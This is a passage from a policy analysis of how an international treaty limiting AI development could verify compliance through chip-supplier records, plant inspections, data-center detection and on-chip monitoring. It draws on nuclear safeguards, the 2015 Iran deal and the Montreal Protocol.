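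The computing power needed to build a dangerous system is also falling. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the operations needed to train an AI system to a given level fall by a factor of three each year, so inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller chip clusters. Their limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to about two after two years and below one after three, when the supplier layer might only just have begun to work. Its machine counts would then be accurate enough for the original limit but far too imprecise for the new one.

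Scher and colleagues propose restricting AI research for this reason. If the restrictions slowed the fall to a factor of 1.3 a year, the limit would still be about four H100-equivalents after five years. But they can't rule out a sudden advance. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

Other layers get weaker at the same time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts and says that chips do about 1.6 times more work per watt each year. If that continued, and the computation needed for a given capability also kept falling about threefold a year, the power needed would fall almost fivefold a year. A project that needs 130 megawatts today would need little more than one megawatt after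 three years, so inspectors couldn't rely on power records to find it. Supplier evidence would then be more valuable, even though each undeclared machine would do more damage.

Forecasts differ on when AI will be advanced enough for this to matter. *AI 2040* has superintelligence arriving in 2030 if there is no deal. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median dates for AI that can automate AI research range from 2028 to 2033. They think substantially superhuman AI could follow within months or a few years.

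If unrestricted sales of bonders ended in 2028 and set-up took two years, the supplier layer would work from 2030 until 2033 on average and 2035 at the latest. It would start too late if the earliest forecasts of dangerous systems are right. If dangerous systems are decades away, it would fail long before they arrived, but governments would have had plenty of time to build something more durable. The layer is worth most if a secret project first becomes dangerous in the early 2030s.

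### What nuclear inspectors do about technical delays

The IAEA already plans its inspections around a technical delay. For each kind of nuclear material, it estimates the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. This estimate helps determine how often inspectors have to check the material. The table lists the detection goals in force in 2005, taken from *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005), beside the conversion times in the agency's 2022 glossary.

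| Starting material | Conversion time | Detection goal in 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| Oxides and other unirradiated compounds or mixtures of these | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium or thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

The IAEA makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that the state already has all the necessary facilities, has tested the process and has finished the bomb's other components. Cochran finds the IAEA's estimate of 7–10 days for metal reasonable, because Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less.

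He is more critical of the detection goals. Making the parts from metal takes less time than the one-month goal allows, so a state could finish before inspectors noticed. A month is also too short for diplomacy to stop the state, since IAEA staff would still have to report to the agency's board, and the board to the UN Security Council. The agency inspected less often than the goals required because it lacked resources and member states resisted. The US think tank FDD (2017) reports that, in evaluating its own work, the IAEA has put more weight on whether a bomb's worth of material is missing than on whether inspectors would have noticed in time.

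Treaty designers could calculate a conversion time for diverted memory dies. In the earlier example, one slow bonder needed just over two months to stack the memory for a thousand Ascend 950DTs, which could then reach Scher and colleagues' training limit in 29 days. The conversion time would be about three months, excluding packaging and assembly. Three bonders at 500 dies an hour would finish the stacking in less than five days and cut the total to about a month. To catch the diversion before the training run ended, inspectors would therefore have to check declared memory plants at least monthly.

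Replication time differs from conversion time because a state has to convert material each time it diverts some, but only has to copy the bonder once. If inspectors followed the IAEA's example, they would assume that the state already had a hidden bonder and schedule their visits accordingly. Supplier evidence could justify less frequent visits as long as inspectors had good reason to trust it, much as the IAEA allows longer detection goals for states where it has found no sign of undeclared activity. A treaty can also try to lengthen the delay, as the 2015 Iran nuclear deal did by limiting enrichment.

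A conversion time is useful only if inspectors notice the diversion it is measured from. Cochran estimates that plants that extract plutonium from used fuel can't account for 0.5–1% of what passes through them, so a state with a large plant could take a bomb's worth in about a month without detection. Memory plants have the same problem. An error of one percentage point in the declared yield could hide 40,000 stacks in the earlier example, and inspectors who visited every month but trusted the plant's figures would miss them.

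### Whether the layer is worth building

Scher and colleagues describe the AI chip supply chain as easy to monitor and hard to replicate in secret. The strongest reason to agree is that a secret producer needs processors and memory dies as well as bonders. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments dismantled the existing chips and supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. They also acknowledge that China already has an emerging supply chain that makes some notable AI chips. The website of the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies has an almost identical passage that omits this point, but both texts come from the same draft, so the website isn't independent support.

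Koopmanschap and Barten expect the supply chain to stay concentrated in the coming years, though they don't say how many. They point out that governments could halt all production if monitoring failed, because there are so few chip plants, packaging facilities and memory makers. Even when secret chip plants become feasible, they should be larger and easier to find than the data centers they supply. Hidden data centers would then be the treaty's weaker point, so a copied tool would matter less.

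Both arguments fit the whole chain better than they fit bonders. A site that only stacks diverted dies doesn't need its own processor or memory plant. The market could also stay concentrated after the layer had failed. Hanmi could still be selling 71% of the world's thermocompression bonders when a Chinese company built the dozen machines needed for a violation.

Supporters of the layer can accept that it will fail and still want it while inspectors develop other methods. Scher and colleagues think it will take another two to five years to develop secure mechanisms built into AI chips that would let inspectors monitor the chips remotely. Fitting these mechanisms to existing chips might take one or two years more. The total is three to seven years, the same range as the replication time. If the two times are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, the supplier layer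 has a 50% chance of lasting until the new mechanisms are ready. If it fails before then, the average gap is 16 months.

The new mechanisms wouldn't replace the supplier layer directly, because a secretly made accelerator wouldn't contain them. But declared data centers would need fewer inspectors, so some could look for hidden data centers instead. Scher and colleagues also estimate that if the US paused AI development on its own, it would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Three years would be a long time by comparison, provided the supplier layer delayed a violation for that long.

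But negotiators can only ask for so much. The supplier layer needs the inspected state's consent, and the supplier states would probably have to promise continued sales and servicing in return. The House Select Committee argues that the US and its allies still control the chokepoints China depends on and have not made full use of them. A government that shares this view could reasonably object to using this advantage to get sales reports that will soon be worthless, and might prefer permanent inspection rights at memory plants. The bargain is even worse because a treaty body that has built its staff and procedures around supplier reports will find it hard to admit that they no longer mean much.

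The advantage is also temporary, because supplier states will lose their bargaining power once China can make its own bonders. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) treats the belief that US controls will throttle China's own chip production as one of the assumptions that could cause US policy to fail. If that belief is wrong, the supplier states have less time to use their position than they think. That is a reason to make a deal early, but it doesn't settle what they should ask for.

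The choice between a temporary layer and a permanent one may depend on how long the treaty lasts. Suppose negotiators can obtain either supplier reporting, which adds an independent 50% chance of detection each year for three years, or permanent inspections of memory plants, which add 20% a year for as long as the treaty lasts. The other layers catch 60% each year. With permanent inspections, a two-year violation escapes detection with probability (0.4 × 0.8)², or about 10%. With supplier reporting, the probability is 4% if the violation falls within the three years and 16% if it starts afterwards. If violations are equally likely to start at any time, supplier reporting is better for treaties shorter than about six years and permanent inspections are better for longer ones. If the state is willing to wait, permanent inspections are better in any treaty that outlasts supplier reporting by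 at least two years, because the state can carry out the whole violation after the reporting has failed.

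## Moving verification to other layers before the supplier layer fails

A treaty that outlasts the supplier layer needs other ways to find secret production and secret chips. Inspectors could visit plants, follow materials and parts, search for hidden data centers, monitor the chips in declared ones, or rely on people who know about a violation. Most of these checks work regardless of who built the bonders. But several depend on who designed or made the chips, and China already has AI chips that Huawei designs and SMIC makes.

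The table lists the replacements. Most of the building times come from Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which estimates how long each measure would take to design and put in place. The estimates date from November 2024 and assume political will comparable to that behind the US response to 9/11. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the numbers.

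| Replacement | What it shows | Access it needs | Building time | Once the state makes its own tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection of memory, packaging and processor plants | Machines, dies, stacks and rejects at declared plants | Inspectors and cameras inside the plants | Under a year | Still works |
| Tracking of wafers, materials and tool parts | Purchases that don't fit the declared output | Suppliers' records | 1–3 years | Works while the state still buys from suppliers who report |
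| Detection of data centers | Large hidden sites | None for satellites, utility records for power use | Under a year for satellites | Still works |
| Security features on chips | What each chip computes | Chip designs, plus checks for tampering | 2–5 years for new chips | Unreliable for chips the state designs or makes itself |
| Monitoring devices outside chips | Data traffic and power draw in declared data centers | Physical access to the data centers | 1–3 years for sensors | Still works |
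| Reruns of declared workloads | Whether the declared work gives the declared result | Code and data, inside a computing site both sides trust | 1–5 years | Works, but unfamiliar chips make it harder |
| Human sources | Anything an insider knows | Private contact with staff; none for espionage | Under a year | Still works |

### Plants, materials and parts

Inspectors inside a plant can count every bonder there, including domestically made ones, so plant inspection is the most direct replacement for the toolmakers' sales records. Scher and Thiergart think that inspectors could be monitoring chip plants within a year, using cameras, inventory audits and employee interviews. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests checking that a plant makes no more than a permitted number of chips, or makes only authorised designs. A complete shutdown would be easier to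 verify than a production limit, since satellite images and electricity records would help show whether the plant was running.

At a memory plant, inspectors can compare the dies that go into stacking with the stacks and rejects that come out. At a processor plant, they can compare the wafers that go in with the working and failed processors that come out. At the packaging plant, where stacks and processors are combined, they can count finished accelerators. To make a thousand Ascend 950DTs in secret, a state would have to divert both memory and processors and package them somewhere else, without leaving a gap in any plant's accounts.

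But the gaps would be tiny. A thousand missing processors would be less than 0.1% of the accelerators that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. If a wafer holds about 500 dies, the 160,000 memory dies in the earlier example would come from about 320 wafers, or 0.12% of what CXMT processes in a month. Inspectors who relied on the plants' own yield figures would almost certainly miss both gaps.

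Identifiers on the dies could make the accounts much more precise. The blogger nacicankaya explains in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips it made* that chipmakers burn a unique number into each processor die while testing the wafer. The number typically records the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on it, and an inspector can read it through test pins on the circuit board without opening the package. At a plant that used such numbers, inspectors could ask what happened to each die on each wafer and look for particular missing dies instead of arguing about average yields. They would also have to watch the tests and see the failed dies destroyed, since the plant could otherwise report good dies as failures.

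Tracking materials and parts is less promising as a permanent replacement. Scher and Thiergart are unsure whether the raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth following. Wafers, for example, are not very specific, since nearly all of CXMT's went into ordinary memory in late 2025. Tracking moulding compound for HBM and heated bond heads would reveal more. But a state can learn to make these too, so this second supplier layer has its own replication time. Tracking foreign supplies might still extend verification by a few years, and inspectors could then visit the domestic companies that replace the foreign ones.

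All of these checks start from plants that inspectors know about. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* also proposes watching for the construction of new chip plants, which should work for processor plants because they are so large. But it might miss a room with a few bonders, which could be inside any industrial building.

### Hidden data centers

A secret producer also has to run its accelerators somewhere, so inspectors could look for the data center instead of the workshop. Koopmanschap and Barten consider detection mostly workable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tries to hide the data center. A site of that size draws about 10 megawatts and needs large water-cooled equipment to remove the heat, but it fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so such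 a small building with large cooling equipment stands out in satellite images.

Below that size, sites quickly become harder to detect. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. One with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with nothing unusual on the outside. Electricity records also become less useful as sites get smaller. A utility can easily spot a steady 10-megawatt load, although the load could also come from a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine. A 100-kilowatt load is similar to those of millions of mid-sized commercial customers.

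Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure of 10,000 rests on a single open-source analysis. Joshua Clymer built a program that recognises data centers in satellite images. It found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four misses are too few to establish the exact size below which detection fails, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

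Concealment is a bigger problem for a treaty, because a violator would try to hide its data center. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. They also say concealment has been studied too little for a confident estimate. A violator could also split the work between sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a training run on 100,000 H100s spread over 20 data centers with 5,000 each, all below the 10,000 mark. Even if the split raised the cost by 30%, a government could afford it.

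These limits leave a lot of room for secret production. Satellites become useful at 10,000 H100-equivalents. An Ascend 950DT is worth about half an H100, so reaching that size would take 20,000 of them, with 80,000 working stacks. If one stack in five works, the state has to place 3.2 million dies, which five or six bonders could do in a year even at the slow rate of 100 dies an hour. The violation with a thousand 950DTs amounts to only 500 H100-equivalents, a twentieth of the size at which satellites help. Searching for data centers might limit how much a secret producer can accumulate in one place, but it can't replace a count of bonders.

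The limit also changes with chip efficiency, because a site is detected mostly by its power use and cooling. If chips' work per watt keeps growing by a factor of 1.6 each year, a 10-megawatt site will hold about 41,000 H100-equivalents after three years. A state that depends on inefficient domestic chips is easier to catch. If its chips used twice as much power per operation as an H100, it would reach 10 megawatts with only 5,000 H100-equivalents.

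### The six layers of Baker and colleagues

Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, group the possible checks into six largely independent layers. They think that each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance on its own:

- **Security features on chips** make a chip keep signed records of what it has run. They offer the clearest view of a chip's work, but hackers could probably defeat those on current chips.
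- **Network taps** copy the data that passes between chips, and inspectors compare it with the declared work. Engineers could add taps to existing chips, though the strongest versions need redesigned hardware.
- **Analog sensors** measure things like power draw to show how much computing took place. Inspectors then rerun samples of the declared work to see whether it accounts for the total. Several of the technical problems are unsolved.
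- **Whistleblower programs** are ready to implement, but their success depends on how many people are involved in a violation and how loyal they are.
- **Interviews with staff** are simple and have precedents in other treaties. They fail if the staff lie well.
- **National intelligence** may work without the inspected state's consent, but other countries can't easily check its findings.

Baker and colleagues describe how ready the layers are without estimating years. The three layers that rely on people could be available soonest. The three technical layers will probably remain open to circumvention until research and infrastructure advance substantially. The team bases these judgements on existing literature, 18 expert interviews and its own analysis, in a working paper that has not been formally peer reviewed.

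Their framework is also limited to violations that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, and they warn that the methods may not catch smaller ones. The violation with a thousand 950DTs would fall outside that scope. The six layers are therefore better suited to preventing a large secret project than to enforcing a limit of 16 H100-equivalents.

### Monitoring the declared chips

On-chip security features are the verification layer most vulnerable when a state makes its own technology. They depend on secure boot, which lets a chip run only approved system software. A chip with secure boot could log its work and sign the log with a secret key that its owner can't read. If the owner can extract the key or bypass the software check, the log is worthless. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of this kind of technology. Hardware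 flaws usually can't be repaired after the chip is made, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

American inspectors can at least question Nvidia, a domestic company, about its chips, but for an Ascend they would have to trust Huawei's design and SMIC's manufacturing. Huawei could disclose the design, and inspectors could then check a random sample of chips against it by taking them apart layer by layer, but this is technically ambitious. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) finds that no single technique gives enough protection against tampering during design and production. It proposes combining several, concentrating on the most important chips and bringing in neutral third parties.

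Devices outside the chip avoid most of this difficulty, because inspectors can attach the same device to an Ascend or an H100. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, describes how this might work without any chip that both sides trust:

1. Network taps in the data center record the traffic between machines and compute a hash of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data.
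2. The inspectors receive only the hash, while the operator keeps the data.
3. Later, the inspectors pick random samples, and the operator has to produce data that match the hashes.
4. A sealed computer system examines the samples and reports only what the two sides agreed to disclose.

The operator can't know in advance which samples the inspectors will choose, and one bad match is enough to start an investigation. The system in the draft is meant to be deployed in weeks or months, using parts already on sale. That is much faster than the one to three years Scher and Thiergart give for sensors, but it is only a design goal, and nobody has yet tested the system in a laboratory. The system also needs guards or cameras in every monitored data center. A record damaged by a fault may look like cheating, and an operator who cheats can claim that a fault was responsible.

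Rerunning the declared work is harder when the chips are unfamiliar. A tampered Ascend might also give false results in the inspectors' own laboratory, so they may want to repeat the work on hardware they trust. The operator would then have to convert its code, and the results might match only approximately. One expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that imitating an AI chip in software costs around 10,000 times as much as using the chip itself, which is practical only for very small tests. Reruns also need a data center that both sides trust not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart estimate would take one to six years to set up.

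Researchers disagree about when all this could support a treaty. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, say governments can't verify rules about data center computations today but could after five years of serious effort. Governments would need special monitoring hardware and a data center that both sides have verified. Scher and Thiergart think verification is probably feasible even if governments need it very soon, because inspectors with enough physical access can often do without the missing technology. Much of the disagreement seems to be about secrecy. Harack and colleagues assume that states will insist on using AI for military and intelligence work and that the treaty must cover this work without exposing it. A state willing to let inspectors read its code could start much sooner.

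There is also a crude fallback, which is to switch chips off. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires this when inspectors can't be sure that nobody is using the chips for prohibited work, and inspectors then verify that the chips stay off. This needs no new technology and works for chips from any maker. But it is very expensive for the owner, which gives the inspected state a reason to help develop a better verification method.

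### What insiders can reveal

Whistleblowers and spies can provide information even if the state uses no foreign products. Domestic toolmaking may even give them more to report, because the engineers who copy a bonder and the workers who build it learn things that only Hanmi's staff would otherwise have known. Baker and colleagues suggest anonymous reporting, financial rewards, and regular private meetings between employees and inspectors. Regular meetings help because it is much easier to stop an employee who has to seek out an inspector.

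Secrets of this kind do come out in China, but slowly. The EUV prototype stayed secret for most of a year, and the lithography company Aishengna for almost three years. Both projects probably involved far more people than a stacking workshop would. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper lists 287 contributors, while running a few bonders and a thousand accelerators might take only a few dozen vetted people. A small violation may therefore stay secret for longer than one to three years, and it could be over within months.

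### How the replacements fail together

Suppose a state secretly copies a bonder, diverts some memory dies and processors, and packages them at a hidden site. Network taps and sensors would miss this because they are in the declared data centers. Baker and colleagues describe technical measures against hidden data centers: chips or servers that block prohibited work, and tracking each chip from the factory until its destruction. These measures all depend on inspectors knowing where the chips come from. An accelerator from a secret line would neither block prohibited work nor appear in the register. Of the six verification layers, that leaves only the three that rely on people, which are the ones whose effectiveness is unclear.

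Baker and colleagues point out that a violator will choose the route where it is least likely to be caught, so a verification system is only about as strong as its weakest part. Billions of dollars of sensors in declared data centers would not help much if secret production remained the easier route. Plant inspections are therefore more important than their simple technology suggests, because they are the only cheap replacement that can catch the diversion before the chips disappear.

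Security features on foreign companies' chips can also fail at about the same time as the supplier layer, even in declared data centers. A government that wants to do without Hanmi probably wants to do without Nvidia too, and the same program may fund both efforts. If a state gets 80% of its computing power from foreign chips when the treaty starts and 20% five years later, even perfect features on those chips will then cover only a fifth of the total. This shift is well under way in China. A register of chips has a similar gap. nacicankaya proposes that TSMC publish a tamper-evident fingerprint of its production records, which could help inspectors trace the 2.9 million Ascend dies that Huawei got from TSMC, but it would not help with dies from SMIC, whose records the US would have little reason to trust.

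Several layers also share the weakness of depending on the inspected state's consent. If a state expelled the inspectors, plant inspections, taps, sensors, reruns and interviews would all end the same day, leaving only satellites and espionage. But the expulsion would be obvious to other states, which could treat it as evidence of a violation.

Progress in AI may also weaken several layers at once. If a dangerous system needs fewer chips, its data center becomes harder to see and fewer people know about it. Automating some of the engineers' work could further reduce the number of people who might talk. Drafters who combine replacement layers should therefore pick ones that fail for different reasons. Plant inspections and a whistleblower program are a better pair than sensors and workload reruns, neither of which can find an undeclared site.

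### When to start

The replacements should be working before the state can make stacks with its own bonders, and preferably for a while before, so that inspectors can test them against the suppliers' records. The parties first have to decide how much risk of an early failure they will accept. Let t be the date by which the supplier layer has failed with that probability, b the building time of the replacement, and p the period in which both run in parallel. Work on the replacement should start no later than

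t − b − p.

If replication is equally likely to happen at any time between three and seven years after the treaty enters into force, a 10% risk puts the early-failure date at 3 + 0.1 × 4 = 3.4 years. If the replacement takes two years to build and needs one year of parallel running, work has to start within 3.4 − 2 − 1 = 0.4 years, or about five months after entry into force.

Drafters who planned on the median of five years would start on the replacement after two years and have it ready after four. There is a 25% chance that the supplier layer would fail before then, leaving an average gap of six months. If they start at five months instead, the replacement is ready after 2.4 years, before the earliest failure this model allows. The 10% risk is then only that the supplier layer fails during the parallel year.

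That year also protects against delays. If the building time is equally likely to be anything from one to three years, starting at five months leaves about a 1% chance of a gap, while starting at two years leaves a 25% chance.

Inspecting plants while supplier records are still available lets inspectors measure how many machines they miss. If the records show 200 foreign bonders at declared plants, and inspectors who haven't seen the records find 180 of them, the inspectors miss one in ten. If they also find nine domestic bonders, there is probably one more that they missed. The true number could be higher, because a state would hide its own machines more carefully than ones with a foreign serial number. Once foreign bonders have disappeared from the plants, inspectors will have no independent list to check their counts against.

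The table applies the rule to other replacements, with the same 3.4-year date and one year of parallel running. The building times come from Scher and Thiergart. A FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee) is a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and enforces the treaty's rules. Its tamper-proof casing can destroy the chip if anyone interferes with it.

| Replacement | Building time | Latest start, if building is quick | Latest start, if building is slow |
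|---|---|---|---|
| Plant inspections and human sources | Up to 1 year | More than 1.4 years after entry into force | 1.4 years after |
| Sensors; tracking of materials and parts | 1–3 years | 1.4 years after | 7 months before |
| FlexHEGs | 2–5 years | 5 months after | 2.6 years before |
| Data center that both sides trust | 1–6 years | 1.4 years after | 3.6 years before |

If Harack and colleagues are right that monitoring data center computations takes five years of effort, that work should also begin 2.6 years before the treaty enters into force. If it began only when the treaty did, it would have just an even chance of finishing before the supplier layer failed.

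Even these dates are too late if the state may already have an adequate bonder. If the probability of that exceeds 10%, the early-failure date is zero, and work on a replacement that takes two years to build has to start three years before entry into force. The probability could easily exceed 10%, because Chinese thermocompression bonders are already in customer trials. Work also has to start earlier if foreign toolmakers stopped selling before the treaty began.

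If the supplier layer takes two years to set up, and work on a two-year replacement starts five months after that setup begins, the supplier layer operates alone for only five months. Its main use would then be to test the replacement. It would be more valuable as a bridge to replacements that take four or five years, though those are also the most likely to arrive too late.

Governments can do some of the work without a treaty. Baker and colleagues recommend that they pay for prototypes and invite experts to break them. Funding so far has been small. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024, and another $2–10 million announced in 2025 for security mechanisms in AI hardware. South Korea and the US could also try out plant inspections at SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, to learn how accurately inspectors can account for dies and rejects before anyone has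 to negotiate access to CXMT.

If monitoring of declared data centers is late, the parties can keep the chips switched off until it is ready. They can't do this at a secret stacking site, and the only checks on such a site that could be in place within a year are plant inspections and human sources, so those should come first.

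## Treaty terms for a layer that will expire

The supplier layer will probably fail while the treaty is still in force, and nobody will know the date in advance. The treaty therefore has to settle what happens to the toolmakers' reports, and to any sales promised in return for them, once a state can build its own bonders. What replaces the reports matters more than when they end, because if nothing does, inspectors lose information just when secret production becomes easier. A badly chosen end date does much less harm if more frequent plant inspections start automatically when the reports stop.

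Only the supplier terms need to expire. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has no overall end date. Its limits would stay in place until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which might require, for example, a several-year record of solving the problem of keeping AI systems to their intended goals.

### Four designs

| Design | Who decides | Evidence | How a party could exploit it |
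|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry date | The negotiators, once | Forecasts made before signing | Buy as many bonders as possible before the date, or wait for it |
| Scheduled re-estimation | A technical panel, whose findings the parties adopt | Inspections, sales records, progress of domestic toolmakers | Withhold evidence, appoint friendly experts, or time trials to fall after a review |
| Triggers tied to milestones | Inspectors, who certify that the event has happened | A specific event, such as a domestic bonder running on an HBM line | Keep the event out of sight, or stay just short of the definition |
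| Control lists that can change without a new treaty | The parties, by vote | Technical assessments | Block the vote, or stockpile before the change takes effect |

A fixed end date for supplier reporting is the easiest to agree on but the most likely to be wrong. Suppose, as before, that replication is equally likely at any time between three and seven years into the treaty. If reporting ends after five years, inspectors will spend an average of half a year relying on reports that are no longer very informative, and lose an average of half a year of reports that would still have been useful. Ending it after 3.4 years nearly eliminates the first problem but loses an average of 1.6 years of useful reports.

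Re-estimation corrects the forecast only when a review is due. Even a panel that never makes a mistake would learn of a failure half a review interval late on average. Reviews every two years would therefore only just meet the one-year limit calculated earlier for a treaty body that cuts back its other inspections, and a real panel will make mistakes. The inspected state also supplies much of the panel's evidence. Foreign toolmakers supply some of the rest, and they may have commercial reasons to play down a Chinese competitor's abilities.

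Triggers work without a forecast. The parties agree in advance that, for example, inspectors will visit every memory plant weekly if a memory maker starts using a domestic bonder in production. No vote is needed, so nobody can block the decision. In the earlier example, the milestone had a 60% chance of occurring if replication came within five years and a 20% chance if it took longer, so a trigger tied to it would miss 40% of the early replications. Adding a second, independent trigger of the same quality would cut the misses to 16%, but at least one of the two would go off in 36% of the cases where replication was slow. A false alarm is tolerable if it leads to more frequent visits, but not if it ends all sales.

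Harsh consequences would also give states a reason to hide the evidence. At present a Chinese toolmaker has good reason to test its bonder openly on a customer's line. If an open test cut off China's supply of foreign machines, the government would prefer to run the tests elsewhere, and inspectors would lose their best warning. A treaty could instead reward openness, for example by letting a state that declares its trials keep buying foreign machines.

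### The 2015 Iran nuclear deal

Iran's July 2015 deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, the UK, the US and the EU is the closest thing drafters have to a precedent. It used dates, a trigger and a way of restoring sanctions. However, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015), which endorsed the deal and contains its main text, rules out treating it as a precedent for other states.

The deal's central aim was to lengthen breakout time, the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it abandoned the limits. Common estimates before the deal were two to three months. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says the deal aimed for at least one year, which would give other governments time to respond.

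Limits on bonders can't achieve a similar target for a small AI violation. The earlier violation with a thousand Ascend 950DTs needed 160,000 die placements and 29 days of computing. For this to take a year, the state's total stacking capacity could be only about 20 dies an hour, a fifth of what one slow bonder can do. A treaty that allows any bonders therefore has to detect their misuse, because limiting their number can't delay a violation this small for long enough.

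The deal's staggered terms are more useful. The table lists them as set out in *Annex I*, where they run from the start of implementation in January 2016.

| Term | Length | Planned end | Rough counterpart for memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium, all of the oldest type | 10 years | January 2026 | Cap on bonders in use |
| Enrichment to no more than 3.67%, and a stockpile of no more than 300 kg | 15 years | January 2031 | Cap on HBM output and stocks |
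| Monitoring of rotor tubes and bellows, the centrifuge's critical parts | 20 years | January 2036 | Count of bond heads |
| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years | January 2041 | Count of memory wafers and dies |

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, the limits on Iran's nuclear activities would have ended before the monitoring of its centrifuge parts and raw uranium. After 2031 Iran could have enriched as much uranium as it liked in declared plants, but a secret plant would still have needed rotors and uranium that inspectors were tracking. A bonder treaty could follow the same order. Caps on bonders would lapse once they were no longer realistic, but inspectors would keep counting dies for as long as the treaty lasted.

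The EU was to end its remaining proliferation sanctions on Iran after eight years, or sooner if the IAEA concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use. But a date in a treaty still depends on governments to act on it, and when the eight years were up in October 2023, the EU kept the sanctions because Iran was violating the deal.

The procedure for restoring UN sanctions, known as snapback, was the deal's most original part:

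1. A party with a complaint takes it to a joint commission of all the parties, which has 15 days to resolve it.
2. Foreign ministers, an advisory board or both then have another 15 days, and the commission has up to five more to consider the board's opinion.
3. If the complaint is still unresolved, the party can notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance".
4. The Council votes on a resolution to *continue* the relief from sanctions. If it hasn't adopted one within 30 days, the old sanctions return.

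Russia or China could normally veto new sanctions, but here any permanent member could bring back the old ones by vetoing the resolution to keep them lifted.

The deal began to break down long before anyone completed this procedure. The US withdrew in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Iran started exceeding the limits in 2019, and in February 2021 it stopped giving inspectors the extra access the deal had granted. Monitoring of centrifuge parts, planned for twenty years, had lasted about five. Israel and the US bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. On 28 August the UK, France and Germany notified the Security Council. Only four of its fifteen members voted to continue the sanctions relief, and the sanctions returned a month after the notification. Iran, Russia and China refused to recognise them.

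The outcome shows that three governments can restore sanctions against the wishes of two permanent members, at least on paper. It also suggests that an expiring power forces a decision. The resolution and the snapback would have ended on 18 October 2025, so the three governments had to use the snapback that autumn or lose it. The snapback would have expired three months before the cap on centrifuges and more than five years before the cap on enrichment. Drafters of a bonder treaty could easily make the same mistake by letting the penalties end with the supplier layer while the other obligations continue.

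The deal collapsed before any of the limits in the table reached its planned end, so the outcome provides little evidence about whether staggered terms work. It also does not show that restored sanctions bring a state back into compliance. Iran had stated in 2015 that it would treat their return as grounds to stop meeting its commitments, and by 2025 it was meeting few of them anyway.

### Updating lists under the Montreal Protocol

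The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) is a better model for changing technical terms. Its parties can tighten the limits on a listed chemical by a decision called an adjustment, which binds every party without ratification. They try for consensus first. If that fails, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The adjustment takes effect six months after the UN notifies the parties, unless they decide otherwise.

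They had used this power at seven meetings by 2018. The original protocol required industrial countries only to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons, the best-known ozone-depleting chemicals, by the end of the century. Adjustments turned that into a complete phase-out by 1996, with exceptions for essential uses.

Adjustments take effect fairly quickly. Those that the parties adopted on 7 December 1995 were due to enter into force for all of them on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). Adding a new chemical takes longer because it requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. A 1997 United Nations notice describes adjustments and an amendment that came out of a single meeting. The adjustments needed six months to take effect, while the amendment needed at least twenty ratifications.

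This division would suit bonders poorly, because the change most likely to be urgent is adding a new kind of machine, such as a hybrid bonder that becomes good enough for HBM. The treaty should therefore define the controlled category broadly from the start, perhaps as any machine that joins memory dies. Adjustments could then set the reporting thresholds and inspection rates for each type. The Iran deal addressed a similar problem by limiting Iran to enriching uranium with centrifuges for ten years, which ruled out lasers and other methods.

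The voting rule would need care too. Under the 1987 text, an adjustment needed the support of parties representing at least half of the world's consumption of the chemicals. An amendment published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, replaced this with the two separate majorities. A bonder treaty could require majorities of supplier states and of states with memory plants. But both groups are small, and China would have a veto if it were the only member of one. Scher and colleagues openly accept something like this. Their draft starts with a council of the US and China, lets the parties change the training thresholds after the treaty takes effect, and requires only a small number of parties to agree to a change, to allow a quick response.

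UNEP's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* also requires the parties to review its control measures at least every four years, which is longer than the supplier layer's likely useful life. A party has to circulate its proposal six months before the meeting and then wait six months after the notification, so everyone gets at least a year's warning. That is ample time to stockpile, as Chinese companies did with HBM before the US controls. A treaty could discourage this by applying new reporting rules to machines already delivered, so that buyers could not avoid the rules by buying early.

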